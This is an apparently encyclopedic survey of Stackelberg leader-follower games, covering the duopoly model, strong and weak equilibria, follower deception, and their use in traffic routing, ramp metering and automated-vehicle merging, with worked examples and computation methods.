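# Stackelberg leader-follower games: equilibrium concepts and their use in traffic and multi-vehicle control

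## Leader-follower games and the traffic problems they model

A Stackelberg game is a mathematical model in which one party, the leader, commits to a choice, and another party, the follower, sees that choice before making its own. Economists devised the model for firms competing in a market. Traffic engineers and roboticists have since used it to model road authorities that set tolls, cars pushing into a line of traffic, and fleets of automated vehicles that have to plan around one another.

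### Von Stackelberg's two firms

Stackelberg games are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946), a German economist who published *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* in 1934. The first full English translation is von Stackelberg (2011), *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. Economists of the early 1930s agreed on how markets with a great many sellers or only one seller worked, but disagreed about those in between. The simplest of these is a duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product.

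Suppose the two firms produce quantities x and y at a cost of 8 per unit and sell at a price of 20 − x − y. The follower sees x and chooses y to maximize its profit, (12 − x − y)y, which gives y = (12 − x)/2. The leader can predict this response, so it knows that its own profit will be x(12 − x)/2, which is largest at x = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 11, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. If the firms had chosen at the same time, each would have produced 4 units and earned 16. In *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, Wako and Ohta derive the general result that the leader produces half, and the follower a quarter, of the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the unit cost.

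Both firms would rather lead. If both do, each makes 6 units, the price drops to 8, and neither earns a profit. Von Stackelberg thought real markets would keep returning to this state. According to Wako and Ohta, he expected the firm that had given way to try to lead again sooner or later, so he did not expect the leader-follower outcome now named after him to last. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, concluded instead that firms competing over time end up at the simultaneous-choice outcome (4 units each in the example). Almost the same conflict over who leads arises when the two players are cars.

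### Players, payoffs and two kinds of equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player, which measures how good every combination of choices is for that player. The leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, and their payoffs are $u_L(x,y)$ and $u_F(x,y)$. Engineers often minimize costs instead, which only changes the signs.

The follower's best response to x is the choice that gives the follower the highest payoff once x is fixed:

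$$BR(x) = \{\, y : u_F(x,y) \ge u_F(x,y') \text{ for every available } y' \,\}.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices $(x^*, y^*)$ in which each is a best response to the other. Neither player gains by changing alone, and nobody has moved first:

$$u_L(x^*,y^*) \ge u_L(x,y^*) \text{ for every } x, \qquad u_F(x^*,y^*) \ge u_F(x^*,y) \text{ for every } y.$$

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it:

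$$x^* \text{ maximizes } u_L(x, y(x)), \quad \text{where } y(x) \in BR(x), \qquad y^* = y(x^*).$$

The difference sits in the leader's half of the problem. In the Nash condition the leader compares its options with y held still. In the Stackelberg condition y moves whenever x does, and the leader counts on that movement. (When the follower has several equally good replies, the definition needs a rule about which one it picks.)

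### One merge, worked through

Suppose one driver is on an entrance ramp and can either merge at once or wait for the next gap. A driver already in the target lane can either slow down to yield or hold speed. The table lists the merging driver's payoff first.

| | Lane car yields | Lane car holds |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car merges | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Merging car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The −10s represent a crash, and the zeros a stall in which one car waits on the ramp while the other slows down unnecessarily. Each driver most prefers going first (3), then going second (1).

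In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's choice is a best response to the other's. If the merging car merges, the lane driver gets 1 by yielding and −10 by holding, and so yields. If the merging car waits, the lane driver gets 0 by yielding and 3 by holding, and so holds. The merging driver does better to merge when the lane driver yields (3 against 0) and to wait when the lane driver holds (1 against −10). Merge/Yield and Wait/Hold are therefore both Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. They crash in about 4.6% of encounters and average roughly 0.2 each, less than the 1 that either would get by going second in one of the other equilibria.

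So the Nash condition alone does not determine which car goes first, but naming a leader does. Suppose the merging driver leads. If they merge, the lane driver will yield and the merging driver's payoff is 3. If they wait, the lane driver will hold and the merging driver's payoff is 1. The merging driver therefore merges, and the outcome is Merge/Yield. If the lane driver leads, their payoff is 3 for holding and 1 for yielding, so they hold and the outcome is Wait/Hold.

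The lane driver might try to escape the follower's role by vowing to hold speed whatever happens. If the merging driver believed the vow, waiting would be the sensible reply, and Wait/Hold is a Nash equilibrium. But once the other car is in the lane, holding speed would lose the lane driver 11 points, so a driver who cares about payoffs will not do it. Equilibria that contain no such empty threats are called subgame perfect. A Stackelberg equilibrium is one of them, since the follower's reply has to be a best response to whatever the leader did. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, says in a comment printed by the publisher of von Stackelberg's book that the 1934 model anticipated this idea by many years.

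All of this assumes that the two drivers agree on who leads. If both drivers think they are the leader, the merging car merges, the lane car holds, and they collide. If each thinks the other is the leader, the merging driver expects a hold and waits, while the lane driver expects a merge and yields. The result is the stall, with payoffs of 0, 0. Each driver would have done better even as the follower in either of the agreed outcomes.

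Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, called this failure conflict. They simulated a similar game, in which a car approaching a parked fire truck has to change lanes ahead of a neighbor or behind it, under all four combinations of beliefs about who leads. When both cars assumed they were following, neither had completed its maneuver by the ten-second cutoff. When both assumed they were leading, they almost always failed to finish safely. Two one-tenth-scale model cars, each programmed to lead, also collided in tests by Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*. Geary and colleagues suggest two solutions. The cars can settle their roles before they play, or designers can choose payoffs so that the outcome is the same whichever car leads.

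### Four uses on the road

The oldest of the four traffic uses concerns route choice. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, described two traffic patterns. In the first, now known as a Wardrop equilibrium, no driver can shorten the trip by changing route alone, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. It is a Nash equilibrium among so many drivers that each one's effect on the traffic is negligible. The second, the system optimum, has the lowest total travel time. The two usually differ, even on a two-road network, because a driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind and does not take that delay into account. The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of total travel time when drivers choose their own routes to total travel time at the system optimum. A value of 1.25 means that selfish choice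 can increase total travel time by up to a quarter.

In the routing game, the leader is an operator who controls the routes of some share of the traffic, such as a fleet of automated taxis, and the followers are all the other drivers. The operator assigns its vehicles first, choosing the routes that give it the best outcome once the other drivers have responded by settling into a Wardrop equilibrium. Each follower wants a short trip. A public body acting as leader would want low total travel time, while a company may care about its own vehicles. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) contrasts this with Nash routing, in which the fleet and the human drivers choose simultaneously and neither side anticipates the other. A road authority can also lead without routing any vehicles. In *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026),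 the leader sets tolls or adds capacity, and drivers respond with a Wardrop equilibrium under the new conditions.

Ramp metering uses a traffic signal on a freeway entrance to let cars in at a limited rate. This can save time overall because a jammed freeway discharges some 5–10% fewer cars than the same road just before it jams (Papageorgiou, Diakaki and colleagues, 2003, *Review of Road Traffic Control Strategies*). Suppose 7,200 cars an hour try to use a road that can carry 6,000. If it jams, only 5,700 get through and the queue grows by 1,500 an hour. If a meter keeps the freeway just short of jamming, 6,000 get through and the queue, part of which is now on the ramp, grows by 1,200. The queue and the time people lose in it are then a fifth smaller. Metering can also prevent jams from backing up past an exit and trapping drivers who were about to leave.

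The leader here is the authority that sets the metering rates, and it aims to minimize the total time all vehicles spend, including in ramp queues. The followers are drivers, who each want a quick trip. The calculation by Papageorgiou and colleagues assumes that the controls do not affect demand at each entrance. But drivers who meet a long ramp queue can go to the next ramp, cut through town, or leave home earlier, and an authority that ignores this may set its signals for demand that has since shifted. A leader-follower model is useful because it includes these reactions in the authority's problem.

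The table treats merging as a choice between merging and waiting, but planners for real vehicles use finer choices. One car is the leader and the other is the follower, and each aims to keep its speed without a collision. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) sets the car on the ramp against one competing car in the main lane, which is identified from the vehicles' predicted positions. In the intersection controllers of Kataria and colleagues, each car picks an acceleration, and its cost depends on how far it strays from its desired speed, how hard it accelerates or brakes, and how close it comes to the other car.

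Such a controller plays the game repeatedly as the cars approach, using receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. The computer plans some seconds ahead, carries out only the first step or so, checks everyone's current position, and plans again. Geary and colleagues planned four seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds and followed each plan for two steps before replanning. The small cars of Kataria and colleagues looked 1.5 seconds ahead and updated their decision 100 times a second. Replanning lets a car correct for surprises, but it also means that a leader's commitment in the software lasts a few tenths of a second at most.

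*Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) studies teams of more than two vehicles that plan in order. The first vehicle plans its path, anticipating how the others will respond, and announces it. Each later vehicle then does the same, taking the paths already announced as given, so a vehicle in the middle follows those ahead of it and leads those behind. Each vehicle's cost combines its own travel with a penalty for coming close to others. A regulator, such as an air traffic controller, chooses the order of play to minimize the sum of these costs. This is hard because the number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of vehicles, and the eight aircraft in the paper's running example can be ordered in 40,320 ways. The regulator broadcasts the order to every vehicle, which removes the conflict over who leads.

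### What the model takes for granted

In all four uses the prediction rests on the same five assumptions:

- the leader's commitment is binding;
- the follower observes it;
- the players know each other's payoffs;
- the follower chooses a best response;
- the players agree on who leads and who follows.

The duopoly shows why the leader's commitment has to be binding. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn 20.25 by cutting its output from 6 to 4.5, compared with 18 by staying at 6. A follower who expected that cut would produce more, which would shrink the leader's advantage. Firms commit themselves by building a factory or accumulating stock. A toll schedule or metering plan binds an authority fairly well once it is in force. Commitment is harder for a driver changing lanes, who can still brake after starting to move over and would prefer the payoff of 1 for waiting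 to the −10 for a crash. A driver already in the lane who thinks the move is reversible therefore has good reason to hold speed.

Observation is just as unreliable at driving speeds. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* that a follower cannot see and respond to the leader's action instantly. They therefore have the follower choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad, and they have the leader expect this. In the merging table, this change does not affect the outcome. The worst result of yielding is 0 and the worst result of holding is −10, so a cautious lane driver yields without needing to see the leader's action, and the leader merges as before. When mistakes are less harmful, the cautious choice and the best response can differ.

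The leader's best choice depends on its assumptions about payoffs and best responses, which may be wrong. Suppose the merging driver is sure that waiting will let the lane car go by, for a payoff of 1, but thinks the lane car will yield to a merge only with probability r. The expected payoff from merging is then 3r − 10(1 − r), which exceeds 1 only if r is above 11/13, or about 85%. A less confident driver should wait, even as the leader, and a planner that assumes a best response is in effect setting r to 1. In the routing game, the leader has to predict the responses of many drivers. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* lets the operator use any method to predict how the human drivers will respond, as long as the prediction is precise.

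Players can easily agree on who leads when a regulator announces the roles, but strangers find it hard. Geary and colleagues argue that drivers with no direct means of communication cannot reach such an agreement. That seems too strong, since right-of-way rules, turn signals and custom settle most encounters on ordinary roads. Designers of automated cars often assign the roles themselves. In *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022), the vehicle with the smaller index value leads. Such a rule helps only if both vehicles apply it and get the same answer, and a human driver has no particular reason to do so.

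Evidence about the model comes first from theorems, which take most of these assumptions as given and derive the consequences, and from simulations, in which researchers can break the assumptions on purpose. Recorded driving, experiments with people and physical vehicles, and finally roads in operation show how closely real drivers and machines match the assumptions.

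## Equilibrium definitions and what commitment is worth

In the merging example, each driver had a single best reply to anything the other might do. Often, though, the leader's best commitment leaves the follower with two equally good replies, and the leader's payoff depends on which one the follower picks. Game theorists assume that the follower breaks such ties either in the leader's favor or against the leader. Under the second assumption, a game may have no Stackelberg equilibrium.

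### A signal and a side road

Suppose a driver can stay on the highway, which is worth 1 to the driver, or take a side road that ends at a traffic signal. The side road is worth 2 if the signal favors it and 0 if the signal favors the cross street. The signal's operator wants the driver off the highway and the cross street moving, and gets 1 if both happen and 0 otherwise. The table lists the operator's payoff first.

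| | Driver takes side road | Driver stays on highway |
|---|---|---|
| Signal favors side road | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Signal favors cross street | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

When the two choose at the same time, the operator gets 0. If there were any chance of the driver taking the side road, the operator would do best to favor the cross street, and the driver would then do better on the highway. So the driver stays on the highway in every Nash equilibrium. Committing to one setting does not help, because the driver takes the side road if the operator commits to favoring it and stays on the highway otherwise, and the operator gets 0 in both cases.

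The operator can do better with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it favors the side road on a fraction p of days, and the driver knows p but not the day's setting. The side road is then worth 2p to the driver on average, so the driver takes it if p is above 1/2 and avoids it if p is below 1/2. The operator gets 1 − p when the driver takes the side road, so it wants the lowest p at which the driver still does. At exactly 1/2 the driver is indifferent, and the operator gets 1/2 if the driver takes the side road and 0 otherwise. An operator who expects an indifferent driver to avoid the side road can set p slightly above 1/2, for example at 0.501 to get 0.499, and so come as close to 1/2 as it likes without reaching it.

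### Strong and weak equilibrium

Let $x_i$ be the probability with which the leader plays action i. If the follower plays action j, the leader's average payoff is

$$u_L(x,j)=\sum_i x_i\,u_L(i,j),$$

and the follower's average payoff $u_F(x,j)$ has the same form. As before, $BR(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower picks the reply that is best for the leader, so the leader solves

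$$\max_x\ \max_{j\in BR(x)} u_L(x,j).$$

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower picks the reply that is worst for the leader:

$$\max_x\ \min_{j\in BR(x)} u_L(x,j).$$

In *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019), Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti trace the two versions to a 1988 paper by Breton and colleagues.

A strong equilibrium always exists if both players have finitely many actions. To see why, take one follower action j and let X(j) be the set of all commitments to which j is a best response. These are the x that satisfy

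$$\sum_i x_i\,[u_F(i,j)-u_F(i,k)]\ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every other follower action } k.$$

X(j) includes its boundary because the inequalities allow equality. The leader's payoff against j is linear in x, so it reaches its maximum over X(j) at a corner, which a linear program can find. The leader solves one such program for each follower action and keeps the best result. On a boundary, where j ties with another reply, the strong rule lets the leader assume the follower will choose j.

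In the signal game, the commitments that draw the driver onto the side road run from p = 1/2 to p = 1, and the operator's payoff over that range is highest at p = 1/2. The weak rule excludes p = 1/2 and leaves every p above it. Because there is no smallest number above 1/2, the game has no weak equilibrium. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) gives the existence of an equilibrium as the reason for assuming favorable ties.

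### When leading beats choosing at the same time

The leader's payoff in a strong equilibrium is the highest leader payoff, H. The lowest leader payoff, L, is the most the leader can be sure of approaching if every tie goes against it:

$$H=\max_x\max_{j\in BR(x)}u_L(x,j),\qquad L=\sup_x\min_{j\in BR(x)}u_L(x,j).$$

A supremum can be a value that the leader can approach but not reach, so H and L are both 1/2 in the signal game, even though the game has no weak equilibrium.

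*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the main comparison with Nash equilibrium. If two players have finitely many actions and the leader can commit to any mixed strategy, the leader's best Nash payoff is at most H and its worst Nash payoff is at most L. The first bound holds because the leader can commit to its strategy from its favorite Nash equilibrium. The follower's strategy in that equilibrium is a best response, so under the strong rule the leader gets at least its payoff from that equilibrium.

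In generic games, H equals L, so the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, however the follower breaks ties. A game is generic if its payoffs contain no coincidences, and a table of payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution is generic with probability one. In other games, the payoff a leader can guarantee may be lower than its best Nash payoff. Suppose a road authority can open a detour that takes exactly as long as the highway, or leave it closed. The authority gains 1 if a driver uses the open detour and 0 otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for the authority to open the detour and the driver to use it, so H is 1. But the driver loses nothing by staying on the highway, and the authority cannot make the detour slightly better, so L is 0.

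Leading can also hurt if the leader has to commit to a single action. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability and average 0. A leader who commits to heads loses every time, because the follower shows tails. Committing to a coin toss restores the average of 0, provided the follower sees the odds but not the result. In every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best such commitment gives the leader exactly its Nash payoff.

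Pure commitments, meaning commitments to one action, are safer in games like the merge. There the leader can commit to its part in any Nash equilibrium that involves no randomizing, and get that equilibrium's payoff. They can even beat every Nash payoff, as in this game between a toll authority, whose payoff comes first, and a driver:

| | Driver avoids toll road | Driver uses toll road |
|---|---|---|
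| High toll | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Low toll | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The authority earns more with a high toll whatever the driver does, so in the only Nash equilibrium the authority charges a high toll, the driver avoids the road, and each gets 1. If the authority commits to a low toll, the driver uses the road and the authority gets 2. The authority can do better still by committing to charge the high toll on up to half of all days, chosen at random. At exactly half, the driver does equally well using or avoiding the road, and if the driver still uses it, the authority averages 2.5.

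Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, show that this pattern is general. Apart from games with special coincidences, if the leader's best commitment among all mixtures is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. The proof shifts a little of the leader's probability to another action, which does not change the follower's reply if the follower has only one best reply. If the other action gave the leader a higher payoff against that reply, the leader would gain from the shift, as the authority gains by raising the toll on some days. A leader whose commitment is worth more than every Nash equilibrium must therefore randomize to get its full value. The duopoly leader did not have to randomize because it chose from a continuous range of quantities instead of a short list. A car that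 chooses its acceleration from a continuous range is in the same position.

A third condition is that the commitment is complete. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* examines a leader who can commit only to a set of actions and chooses one of them later, as a car edging toward a lane rules out some moves but not others. If the available sets are separate intervals that together cover all the leader's options, the leader's payoff lies between the simultaneous-choice payoff and the full Stackelberg payoff. With other collections of sets, it can fall below the leader's worst simultaneous-choice payoff.

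### What happens to the follower

The follower can gain or lose when the other player leads. In the toll game, the driver gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium and 1/2 when the authority randomizes. In the signal game, the driver gets 1 either way. The duopoly follower earns less than when the firms choose simultaneously.

The opposite happens when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms make rival products at no cost, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus the other firm's price. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one announces its price first, it charges about 4.29 because it knows the other will raise its price too. The follower charges 4.07 and earns 33.2, while the leader earns 32.1. Both firms earn more than when they choose at the same time, but each would rather be the follower.

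Von Stengel (2010) proved in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that, under fairly common conditions, the follower either earns more than the leader or earns less than it would if the players chose simultaneously. The game must be symmetric and have a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, and a player's payoff from its best reply must either always rise or always fall as the opponent's choice increases. So both players want to go second or both want to go first, and either way they conflict over roles. Other economists have tried to settle this conflict by adding an opening stage in which the players choose when to move. Leonardos and Melolidakis doubt that this resolves the question and think nobody has yet given a conclusive answer.

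Commitment can also help both sides a great deal. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. Each receives the lower of the two numbers, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis found that the leader's best commitment gives both players the same payoff, close to the best they could achieve together. That commitment is also close to what people do in experiments.

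### The knife-edge

The usual defense of the strong rule is that the leader does not need the follower to break ties in its favor, because it can break them itself. In the signal game, raising p from 0.5 to 0.501 makes the side road the driver's only best response. The argument goes back to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), which calls a reply inducible if the leader can make it the follower's only best response by giving up an arbitrarily small amount. In a generic game, every reply that is a best response to some commitment is inducible, so the leader can get as close as it likes to its strong equilibrium payoff.

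This defense depends on the leader being free to adjust, which the authority with the detour was not. It also covers only the payoff, so the exact commitment in a strong equilibrium can still be a bad one to carry out. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) studied how often that happens. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader a lower payoff. This definition concerns ties under fixed payoffs and does not measure the effect of small changes in the payoffs.

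In their theorem, the follower's payoffs are arbitrary and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure best commitment is also stable. The best commitment is at a corner of one of the sets X(j), and at any corner where the leader randomizes, the follower has another best response. The leader's payoffs against the two responses could be equal only by coincidence, so a mixed best commitment is unstable.

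The difference is seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability of a mixed best commitment at which the wrong reply lowers the leader's payoff by Δ or less is at most proportional to Δ/W. In the signal game, the wrong reply lowers the operator's payoff by 1/2, which is all it gained by leading. Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022) give an example with a larger loss in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*. The follower can stay or leave, and the leader earns 4.5 if it stays and 0 if it leaves. The leader's best commitment makes both choices worth exactly 0 to the follower.

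Real payoffs are not random draws, so the theorem does not prove anything about a particular game. In zero-sum games every strong equilibrium is stable, because replies that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader. The equilibrium in the merging table is also stable, because merging is a pure commitment and yielding is the lane driver's only best response to it. The theorem is more relevant to signal plans or tolls that change at random, and to random patrols.

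A vehicle can reach the same point of indifference without randomizing. Suppose a merging driver chooses how big a gap to take, and t is the number of seconds before the car in the lane would arrive. Braking to let the merging car in costs the lane driver 4/t, while speeding up to close the gap costs 2. The merging driver wants the smallest gap that the lane driver will accept, which is 2 seconds, where the lane driver is indifferent. The strong rule predicts braking, but if the lane driver speeds up instead, or if braking costs slightly more than the merging driver assumed, the two cars are heading for the same space. At 2.2 seconds braking costs only 1.8, so the lane driver has a reason to yield. The merging driver should accept the small delay, because the time saved by taking the smaller gap is trivial compared with the harm of a crash.

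How much margin to leave depends on how far drivers stray from their best response. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023), the leader prepares for any reply that is at most δ worse for the follower than its best one. If lane drivers may ignore differences of up to 0.5, the merging driver needs a gap of about 2.7 seconds to keep the braking cost below 1.5.

In a game with finitely many actions, the leader's loss from the margin can be bounded. Suppose some commitment makes the desired reply better for the follower than any other by at least m. If the leader uses that commitment with probability λ and its strong-equilibrium commitment the rest of the time, the desired reply is better by at least λm. A λ just above δ/m is therefore enough, and it lowers the leader's payoff by at most λ times the difference between its best and worst payoffs. In the signal game m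 is 1, because a driver who is sure of a favorable signal prefers the side road by 1. To guard against errors of up to 0.1, the operator raises p to about 0.55 and gets a payoff of about 0.45. If m is tiny, a margin may take away most of what the leader gains by leading. With the detour, m is zero and no margin is available.

Randomizing is also difficult on the road because the follower must know the odds and the leader must keep to them. A driver can infer the odds only by meeting the same leader many times. Once the driver is on the side road, the operator would rather favor the cross street every time. Ling and colleagues justify commitment by repeated interaction, in which a leader who breaks a commitment gets a worse response next time. A signal operator meets the same commuters every morning, but a merging driver will probably never meet the lane driver again.

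### More than two players

Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Several followers respond to one another as well as to the leader's commitment, so the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium among them, and there may be more than one. Suppose a truck commits to a lane, and two cars behind it then play the merging game from the table. Merge/Yield and Wait/Hold are both equilibria, and the truck's payoff may depend on which one occurs. A slight adjustment broke the tie in the signal game, but here it would remove neither equilibrium, because each car would lose a definite amount by departing from either one.

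*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) argues that the leader should not expect the followers to settle on the equilibrium it prefers, especially if another would be better for all of them. The leader therefore chooses the commitment whose worst follower equilibrium leaves it best off. When the followers have no exact equilibrium, the paper uses approximate ones, in which no follower can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy.

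The leader can also commit to a correlated strategy, as in work by Conitzer and Korzhyk that Castiglioni and colleagues build on. A random device draws a combination of actions and privately recommends one to each player, with probabilities chosen so that no follower gains by disobeying. With one follower, the leader gets the same payoff as in an ordinary strong equilibrium. With two or more, the leader can do strictly better than by letting the followers reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

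Castiglioni and colleagues extended this to several leaders, each of whom can leave the joint commitment and become a follower. They require that no leader gains by leaving, and that no other arrangement meeting this condition would make some leader better off without making another worse off. Such an arrangement always exists. One also exists if the remaining leaders must still want to stay after any sequence of departures. But if the arrangement must also be efficient for the remaining leaders after every such sequence, some games have none. Existence needed checking because an exact equilibrium may not exist in earlier models of several security forces that defend targets without coordinating. The question does not arise when a regulator sets the order of play, as in the work of Hu and colleagues on aircraft, because nobody has the option to leave.

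### Followers who pretend

The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs, and the follower may be the only source of information about them. In the signal game, suppose the driver behaves as if the highway were worth 1.98 instead of 1. The operator concludes that the driver will take the side road only if the signal favors that road at least 99% of the time, so it sets p to 0.99. The driver then averages 1.98, compared with 1 for an honest driver, and the operator's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

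*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the limit on such pretense is the leader's maximin value, the average payoff the leader can secure whatever the follower does. A follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least that much by acting as if it would punish every other commitment. In the signal game, a driver who never leaves the highway holds the operator to 0, so the maximin value is 0 and the driver can obtain any outcome in the table. The follower still has to behave consistently with its invented payoffs, which makes the pretense hard to detect.

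That calculation assumes the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, showed that a follower without this knowledge can find the most profitable lie by reporting different invented payoffs and watching how the leader responds. The number of reports needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The method requires the leader to treat each report as coming from a new follower, which is plausible for an online platform where people can open many accounts.

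Followers can also manipulate a leader that learns from experience. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader observes only its own rewards and adjusts to them, and a follower who knows those rewards can steer it toward an outcome the follower prefers. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyzes a defense in which the leader instead announces in advance which strategy it will use against each type of follower, choosing the list to do as well as possible when followers imitate one another's types. Computing the best list, or even a good approximation of it, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently.

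A single commuter has little reason to try to manipulate an authority's estimate of how traffic responds, because one car barely affects it. A company that routes thousands of vehicles could manipulate the estimate, for example by keeping its vehicles off a road until the toll falls.

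## Methods for computing a Stackelberg equilibrium

Computing a Stackelberg equilibrium requires solving one optimization problem inside another, because the value of the leader's commitment depends on the follower's reply. This is easy if both players have short lists of actions. For continuous choices such as tolls, it is hard even when every formula is linear, and the methods that work on city-sized road networks guarantee at most a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve.

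### Listing every choice

For each leader action, nested enumeration finds the follower's best reply by computing the follower's payoff from every reply. It then picks the action whose best reply gives the leader the highest payoff. With m leader actions and n follower actions, this takes mn evaluations (four in the merging table). The method always finds the best pure commitment, but it cannot find mixed commitments, so in the signal game it returns 0 instead of 1/2.

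Lists of driving plans can be long. Suppose each of two cars can choose among five accelerations once a second for four seconds. Each car then has 5⁴ = 625 plans, and there are 390,625 pairs of plans. A planner that updates 100 times a second, as the one on Kataria and colleagues' model cars does, would have to evaluate 39 million pairs a second. If the cars could change acceleration every 0.2 seconds, each would have about 95 trillion plans. Holding one acceleration for all four seconds leaves only 25 pairs but makes the driving cruder.

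### One linear program for each follower action

The best mixed commitment can be found exactly with the linear programs from the existence argument for strong equilibria, a method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006. Written out in full, the program for follower action j is

$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\,u_L(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\,[u_F(i,j)-u_F(i,k)] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

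In the signal game, let x₁ be the probability that the signal favors the side road and x₂ the probability that it favors the cross street. There are two programs:

- If the driver takes the side road, the operator maximizes x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/2, with a payoff of 1/2.
- If the driver stays on the highway, the operator needs x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 and gets 0 whatever it does.

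The operator keeps the higher payoff, 1/2. Replacing the 0 on the right of the first inequality with 0.1 adds a safety margin and gives x₁ = 0.55, the cautious commitment worked out earlier.

The method solves one linear program for each of the follower's n actions. Each program takes polynomial time, so games with thousands of actions are manageable. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* combines the n programs into one, whose variables are the probabilities of each pair of leader and follower actions.

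The method slows down if the leader does not know which kind of follower it faces. With ten kinds of driver and five possible replies each, there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations of replies, and each needs its own program. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in this case and in games with three players.

### Continuous choices

Tolls and accelerations can take any value in a range, so there is no list to go through. Written in terms of costs, the leader's problem becomes a bilevel optimization problem, which has another optimization problem among its constraints:

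$$\min_{x \in X,\ y} F(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \text{ minimizes } f(x,\cdot) \text{ over all } y \text{ with } g_j(x,y) \le 0.$$

F is the leader's cost, f is the follower's, and the $g_j$ are constraints on the follower's choice. The leader's minimization also runs over y, so if the follower has several best responses, the one best for the leader is chosen. This is the strong equilibrium, which optimizers call the optimistic version. They call the weak equilibrium the pessimistic version. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, points out that such a problem can be the leader's alone rather than a game, with the follower's part serving as the leader's model of how others react. A solver can therefore solve the problem exactly even if that model predicts real drivers badly.

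Standard solvers do not accept "y is a best response" as a constraint. The usual remedy is to replace it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the follower's optimum:

$$\nabla_y f + \sum_j \mu_j \nabla_y g_j = 0, \qquad g_j \le 0, \qquad \mu_j \ge 0, \qquad \mu_j\, g_j = 0.$$

Each multiplier $\mu_j$ measures how quickly the follower's best achievable outcome would improve if the corresponding limit were relaxed. The last condition, complementarity, means that for each limit, either the follower is at the limit or that limit's multiplier is zero.

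Suppose x is a toll and y is the traffic on the tolled road. The drivers' reply minimizes y²/2 − (1 − x)y with y ≥ 0, so traffic is 1 − x for tolls up to 1 and zero above that. The authority minimizes (x − 1.5)²/2 − 1.2y, which means that it would like a toll near 1.5 but also wants people to use the road. The KKT conditions are

$$y-(1-x)-\mu=0, \qquad y\ge 0, \qquad \mu\ge 0, \qquad \mu y=0.$$

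If there is traffic on the road, μ is 0 and y is 1 − x. The authority's cost is then lowest at x = 0.3, where it is −0.12. If the road is empty, y is 0 and μ is x − 1, and the cost is lowest at x = 1.5, where it is 0. The cost peaks between these two points, at x = 1, where it is 0.125. A local method changes x in small steps as long as the cost falls. It reaches 0.3 from any start below 1, but from any start above 1 it stops at 1.5, where the cost is higher.

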